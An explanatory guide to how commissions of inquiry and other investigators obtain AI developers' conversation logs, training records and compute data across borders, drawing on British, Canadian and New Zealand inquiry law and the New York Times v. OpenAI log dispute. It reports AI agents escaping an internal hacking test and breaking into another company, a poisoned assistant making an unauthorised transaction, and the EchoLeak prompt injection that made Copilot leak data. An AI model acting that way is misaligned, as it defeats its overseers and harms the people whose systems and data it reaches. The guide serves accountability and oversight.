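# How investigators obtain AI developers' records, logs and compute data across borders

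## What a commission of inquiry is, and where an AI company's records lie

Investigators examining an AI system's part in a death, a fraud or the failure of a public service depend on private companies' records. The company that trained the model (the developer) usually keeps conversation logs, which show what each user typed, what the model answered, when, and from which account. It also has training records, which document how it made and tested the model, and compute data such as chip counts, job schedules and electricity bills. The harm can happen anywhere people use the product, so investigators will often need documents and witnesses from a country where they have no authority.

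A commission of inquiry is one of the bodies that may seek AI developers' records. A government sets it up to investigate a matter of public concern, and it closes once it has reported. In Britain it is usually called a public inquiry; Australia, Canada and New Zealand also have royal commissions. How much such a body can obtain from a foreign AI company became a practical question in February 2026, when a ChatGPT user killed eight people at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, had banned the killer the previous June but told the police only after the shooting, according to CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI's Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026).

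### Who sets up an inquiry, and what it may decide

Under the UK's *Inquiries Act 2005*, a minister may order an inquiry when particular events have caused or could cause public concern. Only ministers have this power, and *Public inquiries*, a paper by Williams (2026) for the Nuffield Foundation, proposes giving Parliament a parallel one. In Canada, the federal cabinet appoints commissioners, formally through the Governor in Council, and the Government of Canada's *Inquiries Act* (1985) lets them investigate any matter connected with "the good government of Canada". The New Zealand Parliament's *Inquiries Act 2013* covers royal commissions, public inquiries established by the Governor-General, and government inquiries established by ministers.

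All these tests are loose enough to cover a private company's conduct, but Williams observes that British inquiries have mostly investigated state institutions. An inquiry into a developer would probably also examine the ministries, regulators and police forces that dealt with it.

The minister also sets the terms of reference, which set out the matters the inquiry covers, the facts it must determine and whether it is to make recommendations. A British inquiry can use its powers only within these terms, so their wording affects which records it can demand. An inquiry would have clear grounds for demanding a chatbot's safety tests if its terms named the chatbot's design and supervision, but weak grounds if they covered only the emergency services' response to an attack.

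A British inquiry cannot start considering evidence until a setting-up date specified by the minister, and the early stages can be slow. The inquiry into undercover policing took five years from its announcement in 2015 to its opening session, according to *Public inquiries*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank. By then, a company that deletes logs after a few weeks will have deleted many of them, unless somebody has told it to stop.

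An inquiry cannot decide guilt or liability. Britain's *Inquiries Act 2005* bars the panel from ruling on either because, according to the explanatory notes, inquiries are not courts and their findings have no legal effect. The panel can still make a finding from which readers may infer liability. New Zealand's Act is more explicit, allowing an inquiry to find fault and to recommend that someone else take steps to determine liability.

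A panel could find that a developer's safety staff read a user's messages on a certain day, discussed calling the police and decided against it. It could criticise that decision and recommend a reporting rule, but a court would have to decide whether the company was negligent and owes the victims money. Because the panel is not trying a charge, it can follow the whole chain of decisions, and in New Zealand it may receive evidence that a court would refuse to admit.

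Inquiries also differ in whether they have legal powers. A statutory inquiry works under an Act and can issue a notice to produce, a legally binding written demand for documents, things or testimony (in Britain, under section 21 of the 2005 Act). A non-statutory inquiry has no such power and cannot take evidence on oath, so it depends on voluntary cooperation. It has more freedom over how it works, and the Institute for Government found that non-statutory inquiries have on average taken half as long as statutory ones.

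A minister can convert a non-statutory inquiry into a statutory one, as happened with the inquiry into Horizon, the Post Office's faulty accounting software. Obligations under the Inquiries Act 2005 begin only on the conversion date. The Public Office (Accountability) Bill, widely known as the Hillsborough Law, would require public bodies and officials to assist even a non-statutory inquiry that a minister has set up. It would not require this of private companies, so it would do little to make a reluctant AI developer cooperate.

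As of early December 2026, no government appears to have set up a statutory commission of inquiry into an AI developer. The closest example is South Australia's Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence, which began on 1 October 2026 and must report by 1 July 2027. It is examining policy, not what one company knew and when. According to Mondaq's *South Australia's AI Royal Commission*, the terms of reference cover productivity, jobs, education and public services, and exclude national security and cyber security. Information Age's *South Australia names AI Royal Commission panel* reports that they do not cover data centres, and that the state had recently signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI.

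### The other investigators

Without a commission, other bodies have to investigate. In British Columbia, for example, the chief coroner has announced that an inquest will consider the role of AI in the shootings. Several kinds of investigator may want the same log at the same time, for different purposes.

| Investigator | What it can decide | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|
| Commission of inquiry | What happened and why; what should change | Guilt, liability and compensation |
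| Coroner | Who died, and when, where and how | Criminal and civil liability |
| Regulator | Whether a company broke the rules that the regulator enforces, often with a fine or an order to follow | Harm that falls outside those rules |
| Legislature | Whether to change the law; what its committees report | Any individual's guilt or liability |
| Police | Whether the evidence supports a criminal case | The verdict |
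| Civil claimant | Nothing directly: the court decides whether the company must pay | Criminal guilt, and causes that the lawsuit does not raise |

Commissions of inquiry, coroners and civil claimants differ more in their purposes than in their powers to obtain evidence. Coroners in England and Wales, for example, can demand evidence in terms that largely copy section 21. Access to records abroad differs more. A claimant who sues in the developer's home country can obtain documents through that country's courts, without a cross-border request. A commission relies on its own government's authority, most of which does not apply abroad.

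One investigation can also obstruct another. A witness who testifies to an inquiry may risk self-incrimination in a criminal case, and a British minister can suspend an inquiry until another investigation or a trial has finished.

### Where one conversation leaves records

Suppose a man in Leeds asks a chatbot for help with a plan to hurt someone. The chatbot's developer has its head office in San Francisco and a subsidiary in London. It rents computers in Sweden from a cloud host, a company that runs data centres for others.

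The man's phone may keep a copy of the chat, along with notifications and screenshots. This is the easiest record for a British investigator to reach, because British police can seize the phone. But it contains only what the man saw, which was a small part of what happened.

His message reaches the developer's servers with an account identifier and a network address. The developer's software typically adds instructions that the user never sees, passes the whole text to a particular version of the model, and runs automatic checks for dangerous content. Each step can leave a log entry. If a check flags the conversation, a member of staff may read it, write a note, discuss it with colleagues and decide whether to close the account. An inquiry into what the company knew will probably want those notes and messages most. A demand for only "the chat logs" could miss them all.

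The London subsidiary will have contracts, correspondence with officials and its own employees' files, but it may have no access to users' conversations. Some subsidiaries, however, are legally responsible for local users' personal data, which makes them a much better place for an investigator to start.

The cloud host has records of which machines the developer rented, how long they ran, how much data moved and how much the host billed. The text of the chat may be on the host's disks, but the host cannot read it if the developer encrypted it and kept the keys. The Swedish data centre holds the disks and chips themselves, along with logs of power use and of who entered the building. A backup may be in yet another country.

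In this example the company is American, the data are in Sweden, and the user and the victim are in England. The people who decided not to call the police might work in San Francisco, or for a contractor in Dublin. An investigator who finds the server still has to find the witnesses, and perhaps also the company with the right to hand over the file.

The server's location also does not settle whose law applies. In *R v Sheppard* (2010), defendants in England had posted racially inflammatory material on a website whose server was in California. The Court of Appeal still applied English law because a substantial measure of the activity had taken place in England.

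### Custody or control

A notice to produce normally covers documents in a person's custody or control. Custody means holding the document, while control extends to documents that someone else holds if the person can get them. In the Leeds example, the cloud host has custody of the encrypted log, and the developer has control of it because its contract gives it the right to retrieve its own data. The developer therefore could not refuse to produce the log on the ground that someone else owns the disk.

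Jurisdictions differ on how strong a person's ability to get a document must be for it to count as under their control. Under the *Inquiries Act 2005*, a thing is under a person's control if the person possesses it or has "a right to possession of it". Some American courts apply a looser test, the practical ability to obtain the document. New Zealand's Act uses the phrase "possession or control" without defining it.

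The difference matters most for subsidiaries. Suppose engineers in London can open the American parent's logs through an internal tool, but only while the parent permits it. They have the practical ability to get the logs, but arguably no right to them. Under the British wording, the subsidiary could say that it does not control the logs and that the inquiry should ask the parent in San Francisco. The inquiry would fairly answer that the subsidiary possesses anything its engineers have already downloaded, but that would not cover the rest of the logs.

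### A demand that binds and a demand that works

Writing to San Francisco raises the question of jurisdiction, which international law divides into two kinds. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules that bind a person. For example, English murder law applies to a British national who kills someone in another country. Enforcement jurisdiction is the power to act on those rules by arrest, search or seizure, and it normally stops at the state's own border. British police may not arrest the killer in the other country unless its government consents.

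*UCPI DL v Sir John Mitting* (Singh and Jay, 2026) explains that a state also needs a treaty or some other form of consent to execute an order for the production of documents on another state's territory. A British notice therefore cannot by itself authorise an officer to enter the Swedish data centre.

A demand may therefore bind its recipient in law and still be impossible to enforce, which is an investigator's central difficulty. The June 2026 judgment of Singh and Jay, two High Court judges in London, is an example. The chairman of the inquiry into undercover policing had ordered a retired police officer, who had lived overseas for about 25 years, to give evidence in London. Earlier inquiries had generally assumed that such a notice had no force abroad. The judges held that the chairman did have the power, because the offence of staying away takes place, in substantial part, at the hearing: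 "where there should be a witness, there is an empty chair". But Britain cannot seek extradition for that offence, so nobody can make the officer attend if he stays abroad.

It is less certain that an inquiry's notice binds a foreign company. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its statutory power to make the American company KBR hand over documents held abroad. KBR had no fixed place of business in Britain and had never carried on business there. Singh and Jay distinguished that decision, partly because a person who receives an inquiry's notice must have some connection with the events under investigation, and partly because there is a strong public interest in effective inquiries. A developer with a London office and many British users looks rather unlike KBR. But the notice that the judges upheld told a man to come to a hearing, and a developer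 will argue that an order to send files from California is different.

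## Deciding which records to demand and having them preserved

A dispute over whether a notice binds a foreign developer can last months, and the developer's software may keep deleting old chats during that time. Investigators therefore have to decide early which records they need and get the developer to preserve them long before anyone can make it hand them over.

### An inventory of the records

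Which records investigators need depends on what they are trying to find out. Reviewers' notes may explain why nobody called the police, but to find out why a chatbot gave a man dangerous advice, investigators need the chat, the instructions the chatbot was given and the version of the model that answered.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the information that would help explain an incident involving an AI agent, a system that takes actions such as browsing websites or buying things. The table below covers most of that list and adds records of what the company's staff knew. Companies mostly set their own deletion periods, so the last column is only a guide to urgency.

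| Record | Question it answers | Who holds it | How soon it may disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What did the user ask, and what did the model answer? | Developer; sometimes a business customer; the user's own device | 30 days by default at Anthropic in 2025; at once under a zero-retention contract |
| Safety flags and human review decisions | What did the company notice, and what did it do? | Developer; moderation contractor | Up to two years for rule-breaking chats at Anthropic in 2025; reviewers' notes may follow another schedule |
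| System instructions | What had the developer told the model to do? | Developer, or the business that built the app | At the next edit, unless someone keeps old versions |
| Model version and change logs | Which model answered, and what had changed? | Developer | The version label may go when the chat log goes |
| Agent action logs | What did the agent do, and with which tools? | Developer; the business running the agent; the tools' operators | At once if nobody switched logging on |
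| Training records | Did something in training cause the behaviour? | Developer | Usually slowly |
| Evaluation results | Which dangers had the company already found? | Developer; outside testers | Reports last; raw test transcripts may not |
| Saved model versions | Can investigators reproduce the behaviour? | Developer | When the developer retires and deletes the model |
| Internal messages | Who knew, and why did they decide as they did? | Staff of the developer and its contractors | Within days, if staff use disappearing messages |

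The table leaves out chip and billing records, which mostly serve to check a developer's account against its cloud host's.

Investigators can easily overlook the hidden system instructions. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company traced this to a change in the system instructions. An investigator with only the users' chats would have seen the odd answers but not the edit that caused them.

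Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep, by default, all inputs and outputs of the model and of the software around it, such as safety filters. Each entry should include the time, the location, an anonymised user and session identifier, and the model version. Developers should also log what changed in each new version, including the training data and methods. When an agent uses a tool, they should record what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, how the agent got access and what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues would let developers delete complete logs after an initial period unless they were needed for an investigation. That period would be longer for risky uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

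These recommendations have a large gap, because OpenAI and Anthropic offer some customers contracts under which the companies store no conversations unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest limiting who can get such a contract.

They use EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why investigators need internal records. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. They could not tell from public accounts whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's output and its reasoning trace (the text some models write while working through a task). Even the trace might not settle the question, because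 a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

### What different levels of access can establish

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process for investigating AI systems after an incident, organised by how much access the investigator has. With full access, the investigator has the model, its training data and the records of how the developer made it. Partial access covers logs, system instructions and records of an agent's actions, but not the inside of the model. With the least access, the investigator sees only the system's inputs and outputs.

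The paper applies this to an invented case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's developer has full access and can link the behaviour, with high confidence, to examples that someone planted in the training data. The financial firm has partial access. It can match prompts, stored documents and the assistant's actions, and show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a finding of medium confidence. A regulator with no inside access can show that the assistant behaved harmfully, but not whether the cause lay in the model or in the text fed to it.

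The developer has updated the model since the incident, so any test the regulator runs now may be testing a different system. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore want a verifiable, timestamped record that ties each output to the exact model version and settings that produced it. An inquiry should ask for the closest record the developer has to this.

They also rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. The contents of the chips' memory go first, often within a single request, followed by the full text assembled for the model to read. Logs last longer if anyone kept them, and the model and its training data last longest. The developer usually holds the model and training data, so they are often the hardest evidence for an outsider to get. The shortest-lived evidence survives only if someone set up logging before the incident.

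Nobody has yet tested this process on a set of real investigations. Even a high-confidence finding can still be uncertain, because the authors warn that techniques for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate. The process also focuses on the AI system, so it would do little to explain a decision by the company's staff.

### What EU law requires companies to keep

The EU's AI Act sets minimum retention periods for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 12, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, so a log might comply without containing the full text of a conversation.

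Article 19 of the EU AI Act, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system, as the German blog datenschutz notizen explains. Other laws, including data protection law, can change these periods. Article 18, set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, requires the provider to keep technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

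None of these duties applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act to postpone them. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in the sensitive areas the Act lists, such as education and the administration of justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law. Systems already on the market before the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

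Even then, the rules will probably not cover many chatbots and agents. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The same is probably true of a general chatbot like the one in the Leeds example.

The July amendment also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order a company whose AI systems it supervises to retain the data and documents needed to assess compliance with the Act. This power could help sooner, but the Office may use what it collects under its new powers only for the purposes of the Act. It could therefore stop a developer from deleting records but still be unable to pass them to a British inquiry.

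Shutting down a dangerous system can destroy evidence, and the law gives little guidance on how to prevent this. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia and found none that fully specified what people must preserve when they stop an AI system.

### Getting a company to stop deleting

Investigators usually start with a letter, which should go to the developer's legal department and to any subsidiary, contractor or cloud host that may have copies. They should name the incident, the accounts, the dates and the kinds of record, and ask each recipient to confirm by a fixed day that it has stopped deleting those records. They should also ask which records are already gone.

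A letter can have legal consequences for a foreign company even though it cannot force the company to do anything. Britain's Inquiries Act 2005 makes it a crime, during an inquiry, to destroy a document intentionally while knowing or believing that the panel would probably want it. A company that has received a letter describing the document will find it hard to claim it didn't know. In the United States, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a serious incident will often make a lawsuit likely regardless of what a foreign inquiry does.

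A company that takes the letter seriously will issue a legal hold, an internal instruction to stop deleting. Emailing staff does not stop automatic deletion, so engineers have to switch it off for the accounts concerned or copy the data elsewhere, and somebody has to change the settings on the company's messaging apps. For files that should not change, such as a saved model, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend recording a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. Investigators should ask which of these steps the company has taken, because a company that says it has issued a legal hold may only have had a lawyer email its staff.

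If the company refuses or is evasive, the next step is to seek a court preservation order, if one is available. People suing in American courts can ask the judge for one. The Inquiries Act 2005 gives a chair no separate power to order preservation, so a British inquiry would probably have to serve an early notice to produce, limited to the records most at risk. Judges can also speed up disclosure when they fear that evidence will disappear. In October 2026 a California judge did so in Apple's trade secrets case against OpenAI, calling Apple's preservation concerns "well-taken" (Schliep, 2026, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*).

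Police can get records preserved more quickly. Under the US Stored Communications Act, American police can require a communications provider, arguably including a chatbot developer, to keep existing records for 90 days, and can renew the request for another 90. They don't need a judge's approval for this, but they need further legal process to read the chats. Foreign police can ask for preservation through the contact points set up under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Those contact points serve criminal investigations, so a commission of inquiry cannot use them itself. If police are investigating the same attack, the commission should ask them on its first day whether they have sent a preservation request and when it expires.

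### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The longest public dispute over preserving chatbot logs arose in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build ChatGPT, and other publishers joined. They wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how the chatbot used their work.

In January 2025 the publishers told the court that OpenAI might be deleting those logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order wholesale preservation, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*. In her order of 13 May, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), she noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it had taken or would take such steps, and directed it to "preserve and segregate all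 output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. This included temporary chats and the outputs that paying customers received through their own software, which OpenAI had previously kept for 30 days, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

The next day OpenAI (2025) wrote to the judge that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, as well as to businesses and governments. She declined to reconsider. OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein. Its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), argued that no evidence justified such a sweeping order. Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he accepted as a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were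 using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

In October 2025, the court released OpenAI from the general duty to save newly deleted chats, but the company had to keep what it had already saved, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

By then the two sides were arguing about how much OpenAI should hand over. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers first asked for 120 million logs, then agreed to OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to search that sample for keywords and produce only the chats that involved the publishers' works. Wang rejected this in November because other chats could also show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defence. Stein affirmed her order on 5 January 2026. He called users' privacy interests "sincere" but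 thought that the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs protected them. *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it had installed a filter against reproducing protected text.

After these orders, the publishers alleged in a letter to the judge, which MediaPost reported, that OpenAI had replaced millions of the selected chats with others, apparently because it had deleted the originals. In July 2026 they asked for sanctions, accusing the company of destroying logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). Moreno reported in August that OpenAI denies breaching the preservation order or misrepresenting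 what it could search (2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

Investigators of a single attack should find it easier to have chats preserved than the publishers did. The publishers needed everyone's chats because they did not know which users' chats mattered. Investigators usually know whose account they want, and a request to preserve one account does not affect other users' privacy. Those investigating how a chatbot treats suicidal users in general would face the same problem as the publishers, and would do well to propose a sample and anonymisation at the start. They should also move fast, because nearly four months passed between Wang's first refusal and her order, which did nothing for chats already deleted.

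### How Alabama drafted its demand

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, the test involved about 1,200 agents, of which 700 took part in the break-in. The Alabama Attorney General responded with a consumer-protection subpoena, the *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum*, dated 20 August 2026. It contains 16 requests and gave OpenAI 25 days to answer.

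The drafters first defined "you", the party that had to respond, as six named OpenAI entities and their staff, parents, subsidiaries and affiliates. This makes it harder for one company to reply that another has the file. An instruction extends the demand to everything in OpenAI's possession, custody or control, wherever it is.

They then defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" as the events described in an OpenAI blog post as it stood on 6 August, or in a Hugging Face report as it stood on 19 August. Fixing these dates prevents later edits to the web pages from changing what the subpoena covers. The definition also includes any other incident that July in which OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to a computer or account, so OpenAI could not leave out an attack that neither company had written about.

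The subpoena has no general date range. The definition limits requests about the intrusion, but other requests have no limits. Request 8, for instance, asks OpenAI to identify every employee who has raised any concern about the safety or security of any model testing. Read literally, that covers every such concern since the company's founding, however minor. A start date and a list of the relevant tests would have made the request easier to answer and given OpenAI fewer grounds to resist it.

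The document classes vary in the same way. Request 2 covers all documents relating to the intrusion or to the testing that led to it, and the drafters defined "relating to" as relevant in any way. According to Perez, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The request covers all of them, and every draft of every email about them. Request 10 is limited to documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm caused. That wording lets a company prove a fact with a few good records, and suits any question where the investigator needs only the answer, not the whole discussion.

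The instructions about missing records are the best drafted. If OpenAI no longer has a document, it must describe the document and explain where it went. If someone destroyed it, OpenAI must say who destroyed it, when, how and why. If OpenAI never had anything matching a request, it must say so. It must also preserve relevant documents and report any loss immediately. A person responsible for the search must swear that the search was diligent and complete. OpenAI must provide databases in a form that keeps their functions, so that investigators can search them.

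### Rewriting a vague demand

Suppose that the man in Leeds opened his account in September 2025 and attacked someone on 14 March 2026. A hurried inquiry might ask the developer for "all safety records". A better demand would read something like this:

> 1. This notice applies to the parent company in San Francisco and its London subsidiary, and covers records they can obtain from contractors who review conversations for them.
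> 2. "The Account" means the account registered to the email address in the confidential annex, and any other account that the company has linked to the same person.
> 3. For 1 September 2025 to 30 April 2026, produce:
>    - every conversation on the Account, including deleted conversations that the company can still recover, with times, model versions and system instructions;
>    - every automated safety flag on the Account, with the rule that triggered it and any score;
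>    - every record of a person reviewing the Account, including notes, decisions, times and the reviewer's name;
>    - every message in which staff or contractors discussed the Account, its user or whether to contact the police, on any messaging system used for work.
> 4. Produce the rules on reporting users to the police that applied on each date when someone reviewed the Account.
> 5. For each model version that the Account used, produce documents sufficient to show what safety tests the company ran before release on requests for help with violence, and the results.
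> 6. Keep a working copy of each of those model versions until the inquiry closes. Do not send it.
> 7. If a record does not exist, state whether it ever did, who deleted it, when and under what rule, and who may have a copy.

The period extends past the attack because staff may have discussed afterwards what they had missed. Item 6 is only a request to preserve the model, since it is a valuable secret and investigators may never need it. If they do, they could test it on the developer's premises, as Ezell and colleagues recommend for serious incidents.

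A demand for "all safety records" would probably fail because it is too broad and could cover every test of every model and every flagged chat in the world. The company could object that compliance would take years and expose millions of strangers' conversations, and a court might well agree. The company could also interpret the demand narrowly and send only published safety reports, or send everything and leave a small inquiry team to find the few messages that matter.

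A precise demand can fail too, if it names a record the company does not have. An inquiry might ask for "the incident report on the decision not to call the police". If three people made that decision in a chat channel and nobody wrote a report, the company can truthfully reply that it has none. The rewritten demand therefore describes what the records are about instead of guessing what the company calls them.

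Sometimes a record exists but the developer says someone else controls it. In the New York case, the publishers complained that OpenAI denied having possession, custody or control of the logs from ChatGPT's enterprise version, which businesses use. If the man in Leeds had been using his employer's account, the inquiry might need to serve a demand on the employer as well.

Before settling the wording of its demand, an inquiry should ask the developer for a list of the systems that hold records about users, how long each keeps them and what tools staff have for searching them. It should then question an engineer who uses those systems every day. According to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions relied on this kind of evidence from an OpenAI employee, whose testimony, they argued, contradicted the company's earlier claims.

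## Using a commission's power over documents and witnesses

A British inquiry normally seeks evidence by request. Rule 9 of *The Inquiry Rules 2006* requires the panel to write to anyone from whom it wants a statement, a document or "any other thing", and to describe the matters that a statement should cover. The law firm Blake Morgan explains in *public inquiry disclosure rule 9 requests and section 21 notices* that a rule 9 request cannot compel an answer. To compel one, the chair must serve a notice under section 21 of the Inquiries Act 2005.

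Recipients complied with the vast majority of past inquiries' informal requests, according to the explanatory notes to the *Inquiries Act 2005*. The inquiry into undercover policing ran for ten years before its chairman used a section 21 notice to make a witness attend. Singh and Jay recount that the witness, a retired officer, had answered part of a written request and then refused to give oral evidence in any circumstances. The inquiry had offered him a video link, and it later offered voice distortion as well. The same measures might persuade a developer's safety reviewer to give evidence if they are afraid of being identified in public.

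Some companies may prefer to receive a notice, and asking for one is not necessarily a sign of hostility. A developer that has promised its users confidentiality can more easily justify handing over their chats if the law requires it. An inquiry should therefore ask the developer's lawyers early whether the company would prefer a notice.

A section 21 notice must explain the possible consequences of disobeying it and how to object. The notice to the retired officer gave 21 days for objections.

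### Objecting to a notice

Under section 21(4) of the *Inquiries Act 2005*, the recipient of a notice can claim that it cannot comply, or that it would be unreasonable to make it comply. The chair decides the claim and may revoke or change the notice.

A developer could not comply if it had deleted the logs before the notice arrived, or had never stored them because the customer had a zero-retention contract. The chair should ask for proof, such as the deletion settings and a statement from the engineer responsible for them. A London subsidiary might also be unable to comply if its foreign parent refused to share its files.

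Claims of unreasonableness are harder to decide. The chair must consider the public interest in the inquiry obtaining the information, taking into account its likely importance. The Act does not list factors that may weigh against requiring it, but a developer would probably point to the cost of the search, other users' privacy and its trade secrets. It could add that section 17 requires the chair to act fairly and consider the need to avoid unnecessary cost, including to witnesses.

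In the Leeds example, the notes of the staff who decided not to call the police are so important that an objection about cost should fail. An objection to producing every safety test of every model would be much stronger. The chair could then vary the notice, perhaps by asking for the tests on violence first and leaving the rest until someone has read those.

The chair who issued the notice also rules on the objection, which a company may find unfair. The company can ask the High Court for judicial review, but the court would examine whether the chair acted lawfully and rationally, not whether it would have made the same decision. Legal privilege is a separate ground for withholding a document and has its own rules.

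### Who decides what is relevant

Section 21 of the Inquiries Act 2005 covers documents that "relate to a matter in question at the inquiry". In 2023 the British government and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry went to court over who decides whether a document meets that test.

The inquiry was examining how ministers made decisions during the pandemic. It asked for WhatsApp messages between Boris Johnson, the former prime minister, and his advisers. The Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, supplied messages from threads involving one adviser, Henry Cook, but blacked out passages it considered "unambiguously irrelevant". It later said these passages made up about a third of the messages.

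On 28 April 2023 the chair, Heather Hallett, served a section 21 notice on the Cabinet Office. She wanted unredacted messages from both men's devices, covering just over two years, along with Johnson's diaries and 24 of his notebooks. The notice covered group chats about the government's response to Covid and exchanges with named people. The department asked her to revoke the notice and, when she refused, applied for judicial review, though Johnson was willing to hand everything over.

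The department argued that the notice was unlawful because it was bound to bring in irrelevant messages. On this view, a single irrelevant document would invalidate a notice. The department wanted the notice limited to relevant material, which would have let its own staff decide what to black out.

In *Cabinet Off v Chair of UK Covid 19 Inquiry*, Dingemans and Garnham (2023) rejected the claim. They held that an inquiry may "fish", meaning it may make informed but speculative requests that might open new lines of investigation. Such requests will always bring in some irrelevant material. The notice was valid because the classes of document it described related to the inquiry's subject, even if some messages within them did not.

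The holder of a document is badly placed to judge its relevance, because someone outside an inquiry does not know all its lines of investigation. The Cabinet Office, for example, had blacked out messages about how the police enforced Covid rules at demonstrations after the murder of Sarah Everard, and later accepted that they were relevant.

The judges also explained how to handle material that may be irrelevant. A recipient who thinks a document is irrelevant can make a claim under section 21(4). The chair will probably require the document anyway, without prejudice to the objection, and then read it. If she agrees with the recipient, she must return it. Dingemans and Garnham thought it unfair for an inquiry to keep an irrelevant document, especially one with sensitive personal information. If she disagrees, the recipient can still refuse to produce it, at the risk of prosecution, and invite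 her to send the dispute to the High Court, which decides for itself whether the document is relevant.

The Cabinet Office said after the judgment that it would comply, according to Temple Garden Chambers' *Divisional Court gives judgment in Covid Inquiry WhatsApp JR* (2023). The inquiry had first warned the department ten months earlier that it would probably want WhatsApp messages.

The ruling would help an inquiry that wanted the Leeds attacker's whole chatbot account. He may also have asked the chatbot about recipes or his health, and the developer could not insist on removing those chats first. The same reasoning should cover staff messages about the account. When returning irrelevant digital files, the inquiry would also have to delete its own copies, and it should say in advance how it will do that.

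The Hallett ruling would help less if an inquiry into one attack demanded every user's chats about violence. Hallett asked for the messages of people making decisions about Covid, whereas most of those users would have no connection with the attack. The judges accepted that an inquiry must not go off "on a frolic of its own", so the inquiry would have to explain why strangers' conversations mattered.

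A developer will also worry about who else sees the logs. The Covid inquiry's written procedure offers some protection. Organisations send the inquiry unredacted copies, and its lawyers select the relevant documents and black out what others should not see. Organisations can then ask for further redactions before the documents go to the core participants (the people and bodies with a formal role in the inquiry). By June 2023, the Cabinet Office had supplied more than 3,000 unredacted documents.

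### What happens if a company refuses

Under section 35, anyone who fails without reasonable excuse to do what a notice requires commits an offence. In England and Wales only the chair can start the prosecution, and magistrates try it. The maximum penalty is 51 weeks in prison, a level 3 fine (at most £1,000), or both.

The 51-week figure needs checking before anyone relies on it. When Parliament passed the Act, the limit for offences tried by magistrates was six months, and the 51-week limit was to apply in England and Wales only after a separate sentencing reform took effect. The undercover policing notice of September 2025 gave the figure as 51 weeks. In Scotland and Northern Ireland, the Act sets the maximum at six months.

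These penalties would not deter a large company. It cannot go to prison, and a developer could easily spend more than £1,000 on a lawyer to read the notice. The weakness was apparent from the start. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 36* (2004) records an MP asking, when the bill was in committee, why only magistrates could try such a potentially serious offence.

The threat of prison matters more to individuals. Johnny Mercer, then Britain's veterans minister, repeatedly refused to tell the inquiry into British special forces in Afghanistan who had told him about alleged killings. The law firm Kingsley Napley noted that he could face jail. An AI researcher who had promised colleagues anonymity could be in the same position.

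An inquiry could address its notice to a named executive as well as to the company. That executive would need to have the records or a right to them, and the manager of a London sales office may have neither.

Section 36 is a more serious threat to a company. If someone disobeys a notice, the chair can certify the matter to the High Court, which hears evidence and can then make any order it could have made in its own proceedings. According to the undercover policing notice, the court could find the person in contempt, issue an arrest warrant, seize assets or imprison them. Anyone who knowingly helps someone disobey may also be in contempt. Fines for contempt have no fixed upper limit, so a developer with money and customers in Britain would have good reason to comply.

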